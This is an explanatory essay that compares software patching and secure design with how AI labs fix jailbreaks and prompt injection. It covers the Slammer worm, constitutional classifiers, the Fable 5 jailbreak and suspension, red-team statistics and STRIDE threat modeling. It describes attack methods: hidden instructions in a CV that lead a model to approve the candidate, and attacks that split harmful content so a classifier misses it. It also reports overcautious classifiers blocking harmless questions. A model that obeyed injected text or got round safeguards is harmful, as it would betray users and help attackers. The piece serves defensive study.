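# What AI labs can learn from the software industry's move from patching to secure design

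## Patching, secure design, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Software security means keeping programs from doing what their rules forbid, especially when someone is trying to make them do it. For a long time, most vendors relied on patching. They shipped a product, waited for someone to find a flaw, and sent out a repair. In the early 2000s some large vendors, most visibly Microsoft, began to address security while designing and writing their products, an approach known as secure design. AI labs, which train large language models such as Claude and GPT, now face jailbreaks, in which users talk a model out of its safety rules, and prompt injection, in which strangers plant instructions in documents the model reads. How much the labs can learn from the software industry depends on how similar the flaws behind these attacks are to those in older software.

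### Vulnerabilities and the patch cycle

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do what its rules forbid. A classic example is the buffer overflow, in which a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input, such as a name, and never checks that the input fits. Input that is too long overwrites adjacent memory. In the worst case, the computer runs the excess input as commands, giving the sender control of the machine.

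A patch is a change that the vendor issues after release to remove a known vulnerability. It doesn't protect anyone until someone discovers the flaw, someone reports it to the vendor, the vendor writes and releases a fix, and the people who run the software install it. The history of a buffer overflow in SQL Server 2000, a Microsoft database program, provides dates for the whole cycle.

In *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, David Litchfield, a security researcher, describes finding the flaw on May 22, 2002, in Frankfurt, where a bank had asked his firm to break into its database servers as a test. He sent Microsoft a write-up with a working demonstration, and Microsoft reproduced the problem and started on a fix. CERT/CC, a center that coordinates vulnerability reports, gives May 31 as the date Microsoft was notified. Microsoft released the patch on July 24, nine weeks after Litchfield found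 the flaw, and Ahmad (2002), in *Microsoft Security Bulletin MS02-039*, forwarded Microsoft's notice to a security mailing list the same day.

With Microsoft's agreement, Litchfield then described the flaw at Black Hat, a security conference, and warned that the next big worm could exploit it if people didn't install the patch. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. In October, Microsoft (2002) released another patch for the same database software that also fixed the flaw.

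Too few people installed either one. On January 25, 2003, six months after the first patch, someone released SQL Slammer, a worm that spread through this flaw. Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed the spread from network monitors in *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003). The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At the start, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to the same researchers' *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). They counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but the true number was higher because mistakes in the worm's code hid some infected machines from their monitors.

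Slammer did its damage by flooding networks with copies of itself, and carried no destructive code. Airlines canceled flights, cash machines failed, and the emergency call center in Bellevue, Washington, lost its data-entry terminals. Many network administrators were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick by human standards. That relieved the networks, but Moore and colleagues point out that it did nothing to limit the spread, which was essentially over by then.

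(One date is in dispute. Moore and colleagues put the discovery in July 2002. Litchfield's own account and the notification date at CERT/CC agree with each other, so May is the better answer.)

Slammer is a clear example of a working patch that too few people installed. Litchfield reports that the patch was completely effective against reinfection. Based on years of testing clients' systems, he guesses that nine in ten SQL Servers lacked it before the worm and one in ten afterward. The exact figures are unreliable because they come from one consultant's memory rather than a survey, but the worm could not have infected 75,000 machines in minutes if most owners had installed the patch. Litchfield and Microsoft had completed the first four steps between them, but the fifth, installation, depended on thousands of server owners.

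### Monthly patch days

Part of the problem was the timing of patches. Microsoft's *Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday* (2023) describes the early approach as "ship when ready", meaning that Microsoft released each update whenever engineers finished it. By 2003 Microsoft had moved to publishing its security bulletins weekly, on Wednesdays, though *Microsoft Puts Out First Monthly Security Bulletin* (Bekker, 2003) notes that it often skipped a week and released urgent patches on other days.

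On October 9, 2003, nine months after Slammer, Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer announced a change to monthly patch releases. InternetNews' *No More Weekly Microsoft Patches* reports that he called the old schedule unpredictable and said customers felt they had to "drop everything and deploy every patch at all times". In the same announcement, Microsoft (2003) promised a way to undo any new patch, fewer separate installation programs and 30% fewer restarts, which suggests that installing patches had been cumbersome.

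The first monthly release fixed seven vulnerabilities, five of them critical. Microsoft (2003) dates it to Tuesday, October 14, while Bekker says it came out on Wednesday. The second Tuesday of the month became known as Patch Tuesday, and other software and hardware makers began releasing their own fixes on the same schedule.

With a fixed release date, a finished patch may wait for weeks while the flaw stays open. eWeek's *Microsofts Patch-A-Month Club* reported experts' doubts about this at the time. Microsoft kept an exception for cases where customers were at immediate risk, which the eWeek columnist took to mean that a patch would come early only once an attack was already under way. Still, the fixed date looks sensible in light of Slammer, which struck when most owners had not installed a fix released six months earlier. If a predictable date got more of them to install patches at all,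 a delay of two or three weeks was worth accepting.

Patch Tuesday still exists, but on a much larger scale than anyone planned for in 2003. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) counts 1,093 fixes in the November 2026 release and more than 5,100 for the year so far. A year earlier, the average was around 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with finding many of the additional vulnerabilities and helping to fix them. *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026) reports that the October release was even larger, with a record 1,413 fixes.

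Finding and fixing vulnerabilities has become far faster, but installing the fixes seems not to have. Windows Forum's *Microsoft's 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the company devices in one sample had installed an update two weeks after its release. This is only one figure, but it is consistent with the other evidence on patching.

The gap matters more than it used to because AI helps attackers learn from patches. Anyone can compare the repaired program with the old one, work out what the vendor changed, and use the flaw to attack people who haven't yet installed the patch. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research group, says in Otto's report that AI is better at this than at finding new flaws in software whose source code is secret. Google's threat analysts have seen the same pattern in real attacks,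 and told Greig (2026), in *Google*, that hackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and exploit flaws that vendors have already fixed.

An executive at the patching company Ivanti told Krebs that vendors and researchers had cataloged some 95,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by early November, while the US government's list of those known to be under attack had grown by only 217, or about one for every 440 cataloged. A company that can spot the dangerous ones early doesn't need to treat every patch as an emergency.

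### What secure design adds

In Ballmer's 2003 announcement, Microsoft promised better patching and changes to Windows that would help it withstand attacks when a patch was not yet available or installed. Buffer overruns, the kind of flaw behind Slammer, were among the four targets Microsoft named for Windows XP. This thinking went back at least to January 2002, when Bill Gates wrote to all employees that security must come before new features, as Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* recounts.

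Secure by design means building a product to prevent or contain vulnerabilities from the start. The fullest official statement of the idea is joint guidance from US security agencies and their counterparts in a dozen other countries, updated in October 2023 and available as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview*. The agencies complain that manufacturers have relied on fixing flaws after customers have the product, and have left customers to apply the patches at their own expense. They want manufacturers to take on that burden.

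The agencies also describe a weakness in patching that is unrelated to how slowly customers install patches. A manufacturer learns that one part of its product fails to check input properly, and fixes that part. Researchers or attackers then find the same mistake elsewhere in the code. The manufacturer can keep fixing each instance without addressing the shared cause. Secure design addresses that cause, for instance by changing the programming language or the standard way of handling input, so that engineers can no longer easily make the mistake anywhere. The agencies think this can be effective because a large share of vulnerabilities come from a fairly small number of root causes.

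Secure design does not make patching unnecessary. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance, secure-by-design products "will continue to suffer vulnerabilities". Good design should leave a vendor with fewer vulnerabilities to patch and reduce what an attacker can take by exploiting one, but the vendor still needs a way to learn about vulnerabilities and fix them. The guidance also explicitly covers makers of AI systems and models, though some practices may need to change to suit them.

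### How labs put limits on a language model

A large language model continues a passage of text by predicting the next token (a word or part of one), adding it, and predicting again. This process does not rule out dangerous text, so developers add limits, mainly in three ways.

The lab first uses safety training to teach the model to decline certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. This training creates a strong tendency to refuse, spread across the billions of numbers that make up the model, so no engineer can point to a line of code that forbids a particular thing.

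The system prompt is the written instructions that a developer places before the user's message. A company that builds a product on someone else's model, usually called the operator, might instruct the assistant to discuss only the company's own products. The model receives these instructions in the same stream of text as the user's message and any documents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that developers combine their instructions with untrusted content and then act as if the model enforced a firm boundary between them, which it does not.

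A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers the company uses to guard against cyberattacks. These smaller systems run during the conversation and stop the model from responding when they detect a potentially harmful request or answer.

Classifiers let some dangerous requests through and block some harmless ones. The second kind of mistake is called a false positive. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably innocent, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The company calls this band a safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch. It knew that this would frustrate people with legitimate work,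 but the wider margin let it offer the model's other abilities to the general public.

When an ordinary program lets only the account holder open a file, that rule is written in code that an engineer can read and test. Safety training and system prompts work differently, by shifting what the model is likely to write. A classifier is separate from the model, but it was also trained on examples and can be fooled. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to people who try to get around its safeguards, so it combines several imperfect defenses.

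### Who attacks, and who gets hurt

A jailbreak is a way for a user to prompt a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a school gives its students an AI tutor that will explain anything but won't write graded essays. A student keeps rephrasing the request until the tutor writes the essay, then deceives the teacher by handing it in.

Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behavior. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, and Anthropic worries about this kind most. The stakes are much higher when the model is capable enough to help with a cyberattack, where the harm falls on the victims of the attack rather than on the person who jailbroke the model.

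Prompt injection works from the other side. Here the attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them against the interests of its user or operator. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has put hidden text in a CV, telling the model to approve it for interview. The model reads the text along with everything else and does as it says. The recruiter has done nothing wrong and may never notice. The candidate has never touched the recruiter's system, only sent in a document. (Security people often call this *indirect* prompt injection, to mark that the attacker has no direct access.)

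| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who attacks | The user | A third party who wrote something the model reads |
| Who is harmed | Mostly third parties | The user or the operator |
| What the user wants from the safeguard | For it to fail | For it to work |

The line between jailbreaks and prompt injection is not perfectly sharp. A customer who talks a shop's chatbot into an absurd discount has used a jailbreak, and the victim is the operator. But the main cases differ enough that a defense against one can be useless against the other. A recruiter would probably want a setting that keeps the model from inviting anyone to interview without a human's approval. That setting does nothing about the student, because the text itself is harmful and the student is the one asking for it. Conversely, a lab can ban a user who keeps trying to jailbreak its model, but banning the recruiter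 would punish the victim of the attack.

Prompt injection also resembles the software industry's usual security problems much more closely than jailbreaks do. In the Slammer attack, an outsider harmed the owners of the servers and the people who relied on them. The vendor and its customers both wanted the servers to be secure, and the customers would gladly have secured them if doing so had been less trouble. In a jailbreak, the customer is the adversary, and ordinary software offers fewer precedents for that. One is copy protection, which people have been breaking for decades.

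Microsoft and its peers developed their methods mostly for customers who want to be protected. Some may work just as well when the customer is the attacker, while others may depend on the customer's cooperation in ways nobody had to think about before. Which of these methods help with jailbreaks, and which with prompt injection?

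## Fixing a jailbreak after it is found

When someone reports a jailbreak, a lab responds much as Microsoft did to the SQL Server flaw. It confirms the problem, then prepares, tests and releases a fix. But the lab has no faulty line of code to correct, so it has to train a model or a classifier to respond differently to a range of text, and then measure how well the training worked.

### How a lab makes the fix

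Anthropic's researchers have published much of the design of the classifiers that guard its Claude models, leaving out some details for security. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. In the paper's example for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and purifying restricted chemicals is blocked.

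After a report comes in, the lab first reproduces the jailbreak, partly to find out what failed. During one of Anthropic's tests, a participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answer, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through afterward, and retraining would not have fixed that error.

If the classifier did miss something, the lab needs to generate variants of the jailbreak to train on. A classifier trained on a single prompt might learn to block only that prompt, and an attacker could get around it by rewording. Sharma and colleagues use a language model without refusal training to write harmful and harmless requests across the whole constitution, along with answers to them. They translate and paraphrase this material and rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks. They also give a model descriptions of known techniques and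 ask it to invent new attacks. A lab can put a newly reported technique through the same process to turn one report into a large set of training examples.

The lab then trains the classifier on both harmful and harmless examples. The harmless ones matter because a classifier that blocked everything would score perfectly against jailbreaks. To keep false positives down, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) adjusted the early designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Before their final design went live, they ran it in the background on a month of real Claude traffic to see how much it would block.

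### Claude Fable 5, June and July 2026

The repair of Claude Fable 5 is unusually well documented because a US government order over a jailbreak led Anthropic to switch the model off. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public on June 9, 2026, with an unusually wide safety margin. It released Mythos 5 at the same time, with the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

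Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company also began keeping customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so its staff could study any jailbreaks found later.

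Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026).

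At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it suspended both models for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally.

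Accounts of what the jailbreak could do differ sharply. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's claims that the jailbreak gave access to the full cyberattack abilities of Mythos 5 and that Anthropic brushed off officials' concerns. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

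Anthropic responded by testing other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak offered almost no capability gain, meaning help beyond what an attacker could get from tools already available. (Capability gain is also one of four measures in a severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic has since proposed.)

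This is a company's assessment of its own product, made while a government order kept that product off the market, so outside support matters. Some comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who created Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic privately showed her the Amazon paper, and she described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped repair it, and the researchers needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris considers all of this routine defensive work. She thinks no one can meaningfully fix the behavior, because a model without it is worse at repairing software.

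Dozens of security practitioners signed an open letter making a similar case. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the results. Their support is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

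The government's worry was reasonable in principle. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if people could easily jailbreak Fable 5's safeguards, the model could pose national security risks large enough that they might prompt intervention in other technologies. But nobody has published evidence that Amazon's technique created risks that large.

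The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, was only peripherally involved in the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI researchers later tested the safeguards from before and after the repair, and Anthropic says they agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". That assessment comes secondhand from the company that benefits from it. It also concerns the safeguards as a whole, and Anthropic does not say whether CAISI shares its view of how serious the Amazon finding was.

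Anthropic repaired the safeguard anyway. It worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behavior in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The government allowed a set of US organizations back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a license requirement.

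The blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic's tests showed could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right about the severity, the fix took almost no capability away from attackers. Its main effect was probably to help get the export controls lifted.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says it is still working to reduce these false positives.

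### How the safety margin works

A real jailbreak can still do little harm if it only unlocks the probably innocent requests inside the safety margin. Anthropic puts all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this minor category. A more serious jailbreak goes beyond the margin and unlocks harmful behavior.

Requests to find vulnerabilities that other models can already find are an example of what falls inside the margin. Anthropic says it does not consider these requests highly concerning and expects to allow many of them, but it still blocks a large fraction so that fewer dangerous requests get through.

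A wide margin makes the model less useful. The day after Fable 5's release, a reviewer asked it "What is protein?" Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gave the result as an example of the model's strict filters. Security workers joked online that they couldn't get the model to do basic defensive tasks. After the redeployment, Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders while the bugs remain.

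The lab can narrow the margin again once it has a better classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an August 2026 update that made the biology classifier block far fewer harmless requests than it did at launch.

### Is this like a software patch?

An engineer can usually fix a buffer overflow by adding a length check where the program copies the input, without changing the rest of the program. A classifier has no separate part for each jailbreak, so training it on a new one also changes how it responds to everything that looks similar. This is how a fix for Amazon's technique ended up blocking people's debugging. Retraining the main model could have even wider effects, because the same numbers produce its refusals and everything else it writes. This is a good reason to make repairs in a classifier where possible.

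Engineers can also verify a patch in a way that labs can't verify a classifier. They can read the new length check and work out whether any input could still overflow that memory, though they sometimes get this wrong. A lab can only run the attack many times, with variations, and count how often it succeeds. Anthropic's figure of over 99% is this kind of count, and the company doesn't say how many trials it ran or how much they varied.

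A good patch permanently repairs one part of a program, though attackers may find the same mistake elsewhere in it. By Litchfield's account, the patch for SQL Server stopped the Slammer worm completely, and the worm had no way to adapt. Jailbreakers, however, adapt to new defenses. After Anthropic's first classifiers did well in tests, Cunningham and colleagues found two new kinds of attack that beat them. One classifier checked requests and another checked answers, and the new attacks produced conversations in which neither the request nor the answer looked harmful alone. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks each answer together with the request that led to it.

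Software patches and jailbreak fixes can both break other things. In 2003, patches caused enough trouble that Microsoft promised customers a way to undo them. But when a patch makes a program crash, the vendor can usually correct the mistake without reopening the security hole. False positives from a jailbreak classifier are harder to eliminate. For any given classifier, a threshold that catches more jailbreaks also blocks more harmless requests, so the lab has to decide how many missed jailbreaks and blocked harmless requests it will accept.

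AI labs can get a repair to users much faster than software companies could. Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control, so a new classifier covers every conversation as soon as they switch it on. Nobody has to install anything, which was the step that failed before Slammer. Attackers can't study the fix and then target people who haven't installed it yet. The fix also applies to jailbreakers, who would never choose to install it.

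That advantage disappears with open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model so that anyone can run a copy. UK AISI, the government institute that helped test Fable 5, explains in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that users can cheaply remove the refusal training from such a model and switch off any classifiers around it. The developer can't patch or recall copies that it doesn't host.

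Developers of open models are in a worse position than Microsoft was in 2003, when customers at least wanted to be protected. Someone who keeps a copy of an open model to misuse it will ignore the update. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with open weights, was one of the models that matched Fable 5 on the Amazon material, and no government order could now take it out of circulation.

The institute sees some promise in removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. There is early evidence that this can work without harming the model's other abilities, but it remains unclear how well it works in practice.

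### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A safeguard that stops 99 attempts out of 100 sounds strong, but an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on the other tries. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each try succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success in *k* = 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After 300 tries it is about 95%. If the lab cuts *p* to 0.1%, the chance of success over 100 tries falls to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 tries is back at 63%. Making the safeguard ten times better therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many tries, which is a serious obstacle for someone typing by hand but a much smaller one for someone using a script.

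The formula assumes that tries are independent, but real ones aren't. If one technique in a hundred always works against a classifier and the rest never do, an attacker who picks one at random has a 1% chance of success, and repeating it a hundred times doesn't raise that chance. Attackers can do better by switching techniques, and better still by learning from their closest attempts, which raises *p* as they go. The lab can also respond, for instance by banning an account after a run of blocked requests. The 63% figure therefore illustrates how quickly small chances can add up, and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

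The 99% from the Fable 5 repair is the share of attempts blocked when someone uses one known technique against a classifier that Anthropic trained to stop it. It would also be wrong to set *p* at 1% on that basis, because someone who finds the technique blocked will try another, and the figure doesn't measure the odds of that one working. Not every attempt in the remaining fraction of a percent does harm, either. Anthropic says the model may then provide some information, but without enough detail to help a cyberattacker.

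### What the tests have found

Anthropic has tested its classifiers mainly by paying outsiders to break them. In the first large test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Participants extracted some harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

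That early version refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical one and tested it on automated jailbreak attempts. The model refused over 95% of the attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues later tested four designs, from the older pair of classifiers to the system they considered ready for general use. They counted a flaw as high-risk if one technique got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An answer was useful if it was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

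| Design | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost of the safeguard (older pair = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier for request and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Internal probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

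The last design needs so little compute because its first stage reuses work the model has already done. As a model writes, it produces internal patterns of numbers, and some of these tend to appear when the conversation is harmful. The first stage is a probe, a very small detector that looks for these patterns. It passes suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier for a second check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a matter to a manager. A false alarm from the probe usually doesn't affect the user, so Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive.

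The reduction in computation is clear, but the gain in security is harder to judge because the figure for the last design is based on a single discovery. If that design were as easy to break as the older pair, testers would find an average of three or four high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts, but about 12% of the time they would find one or none by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments partway through the series, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

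These tests can also miss weaknesses. No paid participant found a universal jailbreak that got the third design to answer all eight questions in full detail. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

An attacker who gets past a classifier doesn't always get the model's full abilities. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions with two jailbreaks of the kind that beat the older classifiers. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Because the size of the drop varies, the researchers expect attackers to find jailbreaks that reduce the model's abilities less.

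A count of attempts gives a careless one-line prompt the same weight as the result of a week's work. UK AISI instead measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, using requests related to biological weapons. Finding a jailbreak for the first system took 10 minutes, with a technique that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

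This is good evidence that a determined lab can make jailbreaking much harder, but it compares only two systems in one of the best-defended areas. The institute found that jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to find. It had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then. Fable 5 may be the first exception. The institute was among those who tested it before release, and Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it.

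The safeguards against hacking on another current model lasted about as long as the better biology safeguards had. In May 2026, the institute's testers took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to give hacking tips, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They then gave OpenAI the results so it could fix the weaknesses.

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the large developers, compared four flagship models. In mid-July it ran common jailbreaking techniques against each model, looking for universal jailbreaks that would help with cyberattacks or with weapons such as chemical and biological ones. It found 63 for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. When experts steered the search by hand, the totals rose to 385 and 231. The tests found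 none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI warns that passing does not guarantee security, and GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that someone has since found a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Still, a model that resists the common techniques is more secure than one that anyone can break for $58.

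UK AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mainly on the effort its developer puts into building and testing them. In its data, a model's capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack.

### A few examples or long-term work?

Labs disagree with some outside researchers about how much effort a single repair takes. Google excludes jailbreaks from its program for reporting ordinary vulnerabilities and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, quote Google's explanation that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

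The Fable 5 repair partly supports them. Anthropic went from one report to a working classifier in less than three weeks, and the classifier stops the reported technique almost every time. A classifier could plausibly stop close relatives of a known technique too, because labs can use a model to generate many variants from a handful of examples. UK AISI also lists the quick repair of universal jailbreaks among the reasons some safeguards have improved.

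A quick fix is less plausible for attacks that work in a new way. Anthropic's older classifiers never checked a request and its answer together, so extra training examples could have given only limited protection against attacks that exploited this. Anthropic had to change the design, and published the new one a year after the first. Bringing false positives back down also takes time. Fable 5's biology classifier kept blocking many harmless questions for about two months after launch.

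So Barton-Cooper and Gleave are probably right about fixing a jailbreak technique once it has been reported, and Google is right that keeping up with new kinds of attack takes years of work. But the need for long-term work doesn't justify rejecting reports, because the people doing that work need fresh jailbreaks to train and test on. FAR.AI's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that outsiders could supply Google with plenty.

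## Threat modeling in software and at AI labs

A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, who may attack it, how, and what will stop them. Teams often start threat modeling while the product is still in early design, whereas they can only start fixing a jailbreak after someone has found it. Microsoft has had a documented method for threat modeling since 1999 and later made it part of the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), its mandatory set of security tasks for each stage of making software.

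Threat modeling carries over fairly well to prompt injection. It works much less well for jailbreaks, because it relies on people being able to recognize a violation.

### Microsoft's method, step by step

Microsoft has used versions of threat modeling with four to eleven steps. *Threat Modeling* (Meier, Mackman and colleagues, 2003) describes a six-step version that covers most of the same material as the others.

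Suppose a company is designing an email program that sorts incoming messages into folders and forwards some of them. One user has written a rule that forwards every invoice from a certain supplier to an accountant.

The design team first lists the assets, which are the things worth protecting. In this example, they are the messages, the forwarding rules and the power to send mail in the user's name. The team then draws a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves between people, programs and stored files. Here the diagram shows mail arriving from the internet, the program comparing it with the stored rules, and copies going into folders or out to the accountant.

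Next, the team marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. One boundary is where mail arrives, because anyone can send it. Another surrounds the rules, which a message can trigger but only the logged-in user may create or change.

After finishing the diagram, the team looks for threats to each part of it. Microsoft's checklist for this is STRIDE, six kinds of threat that *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) set out for the company's product teams.

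| Threat | Meaning | In the email program | Countermeasure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | A stranger forges an invoice from the supplier | Check that the supplier really sent it |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An intruder edits the forwarding rule | Let only the logged-in user edit rules |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | The supplier denies having sent an invoice | Keep logs and require digital signatures |
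| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who shouldn't see it | An eavesdropper reads mail on its way | Encrypt the connection |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | Someone fills the mailbox with junk | Limit the size and number of messages |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | An overlong subject line overflows memory and runs the sender's commands | Check lengths, and give the program few privileges |

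Sorting threats this way helps because each kind has familiar remedies, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* explains. The categories overlap, since someone who gains extra privileges can usually tamper with data too, but listing a threat twice does no harm.

The team can't fix everything at once, so it ranks the threats. Meier and colleagues score probability and damage from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. If forged invoices get 7 for probability and 6 for damage, and the memory flaw gets 3 and 10, the forged invoices come first, with a risk of 42 against 30. Microsoft also used DREAD, a longer scheme with five ratings for each threat. Shostack, who ran threat modeling for the SDL, objects in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that DREAD adds numbers without defining their scales, which can make a judgment look like a calculation.

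For each threat, the team then picks a countermeasure. Shostack prefers that engineers redesign the product to remove the threat, for instance by dropping automatic forwarding. If they can't, they should use a standard remedy, and invent their own only with caution. They may accept the risk if company policy allows it. Finally, testers use the threat model to write tests, such as sending the program a forged invoice to see whether it gets through.

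### How good the evidence is

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) reports that Microsoft's central security team considered threat modeling the highest-priority part of the SDL. It adds that bug counts understate how useful threat modeling is. Reviewers can count the bugs they find in code, but if a team drops a feature such as automatic forwarding at the design stage, nobody can count the bugs its code would have contained.

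This is probably true, but one could defend a useless method the same way. Lipner and Howard acknowledge that the ranking is a matter of opinion, and that opinion came from the people running the process. They also warn that a threat model achieves nothing if nobody acts on it.

The same team valued penetration testing much less as a way to make software secure. In a penetration test, testers attack a nearly finished product. If they find many flaws, Lipner and Howard want the developers to redo the earlier work as well as fix those flaws. AI labs rely heavily on this kind of testing, usually called red-teaming, for jailbreaks.

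Outside researchers have measured how many threats people find with STRIDE. For *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students analyze an online newspaper system in small teams. In the main part of the study, the teams found 1.8 valid threats an hour, and 81% of the threats they reported were correct. But across the whole study they overlooked 64–69% of the threats in Microsoft's catalog that applied to the system, and they didn't realize how much they had missed. The students were beginners, so professionals would presumably do better.

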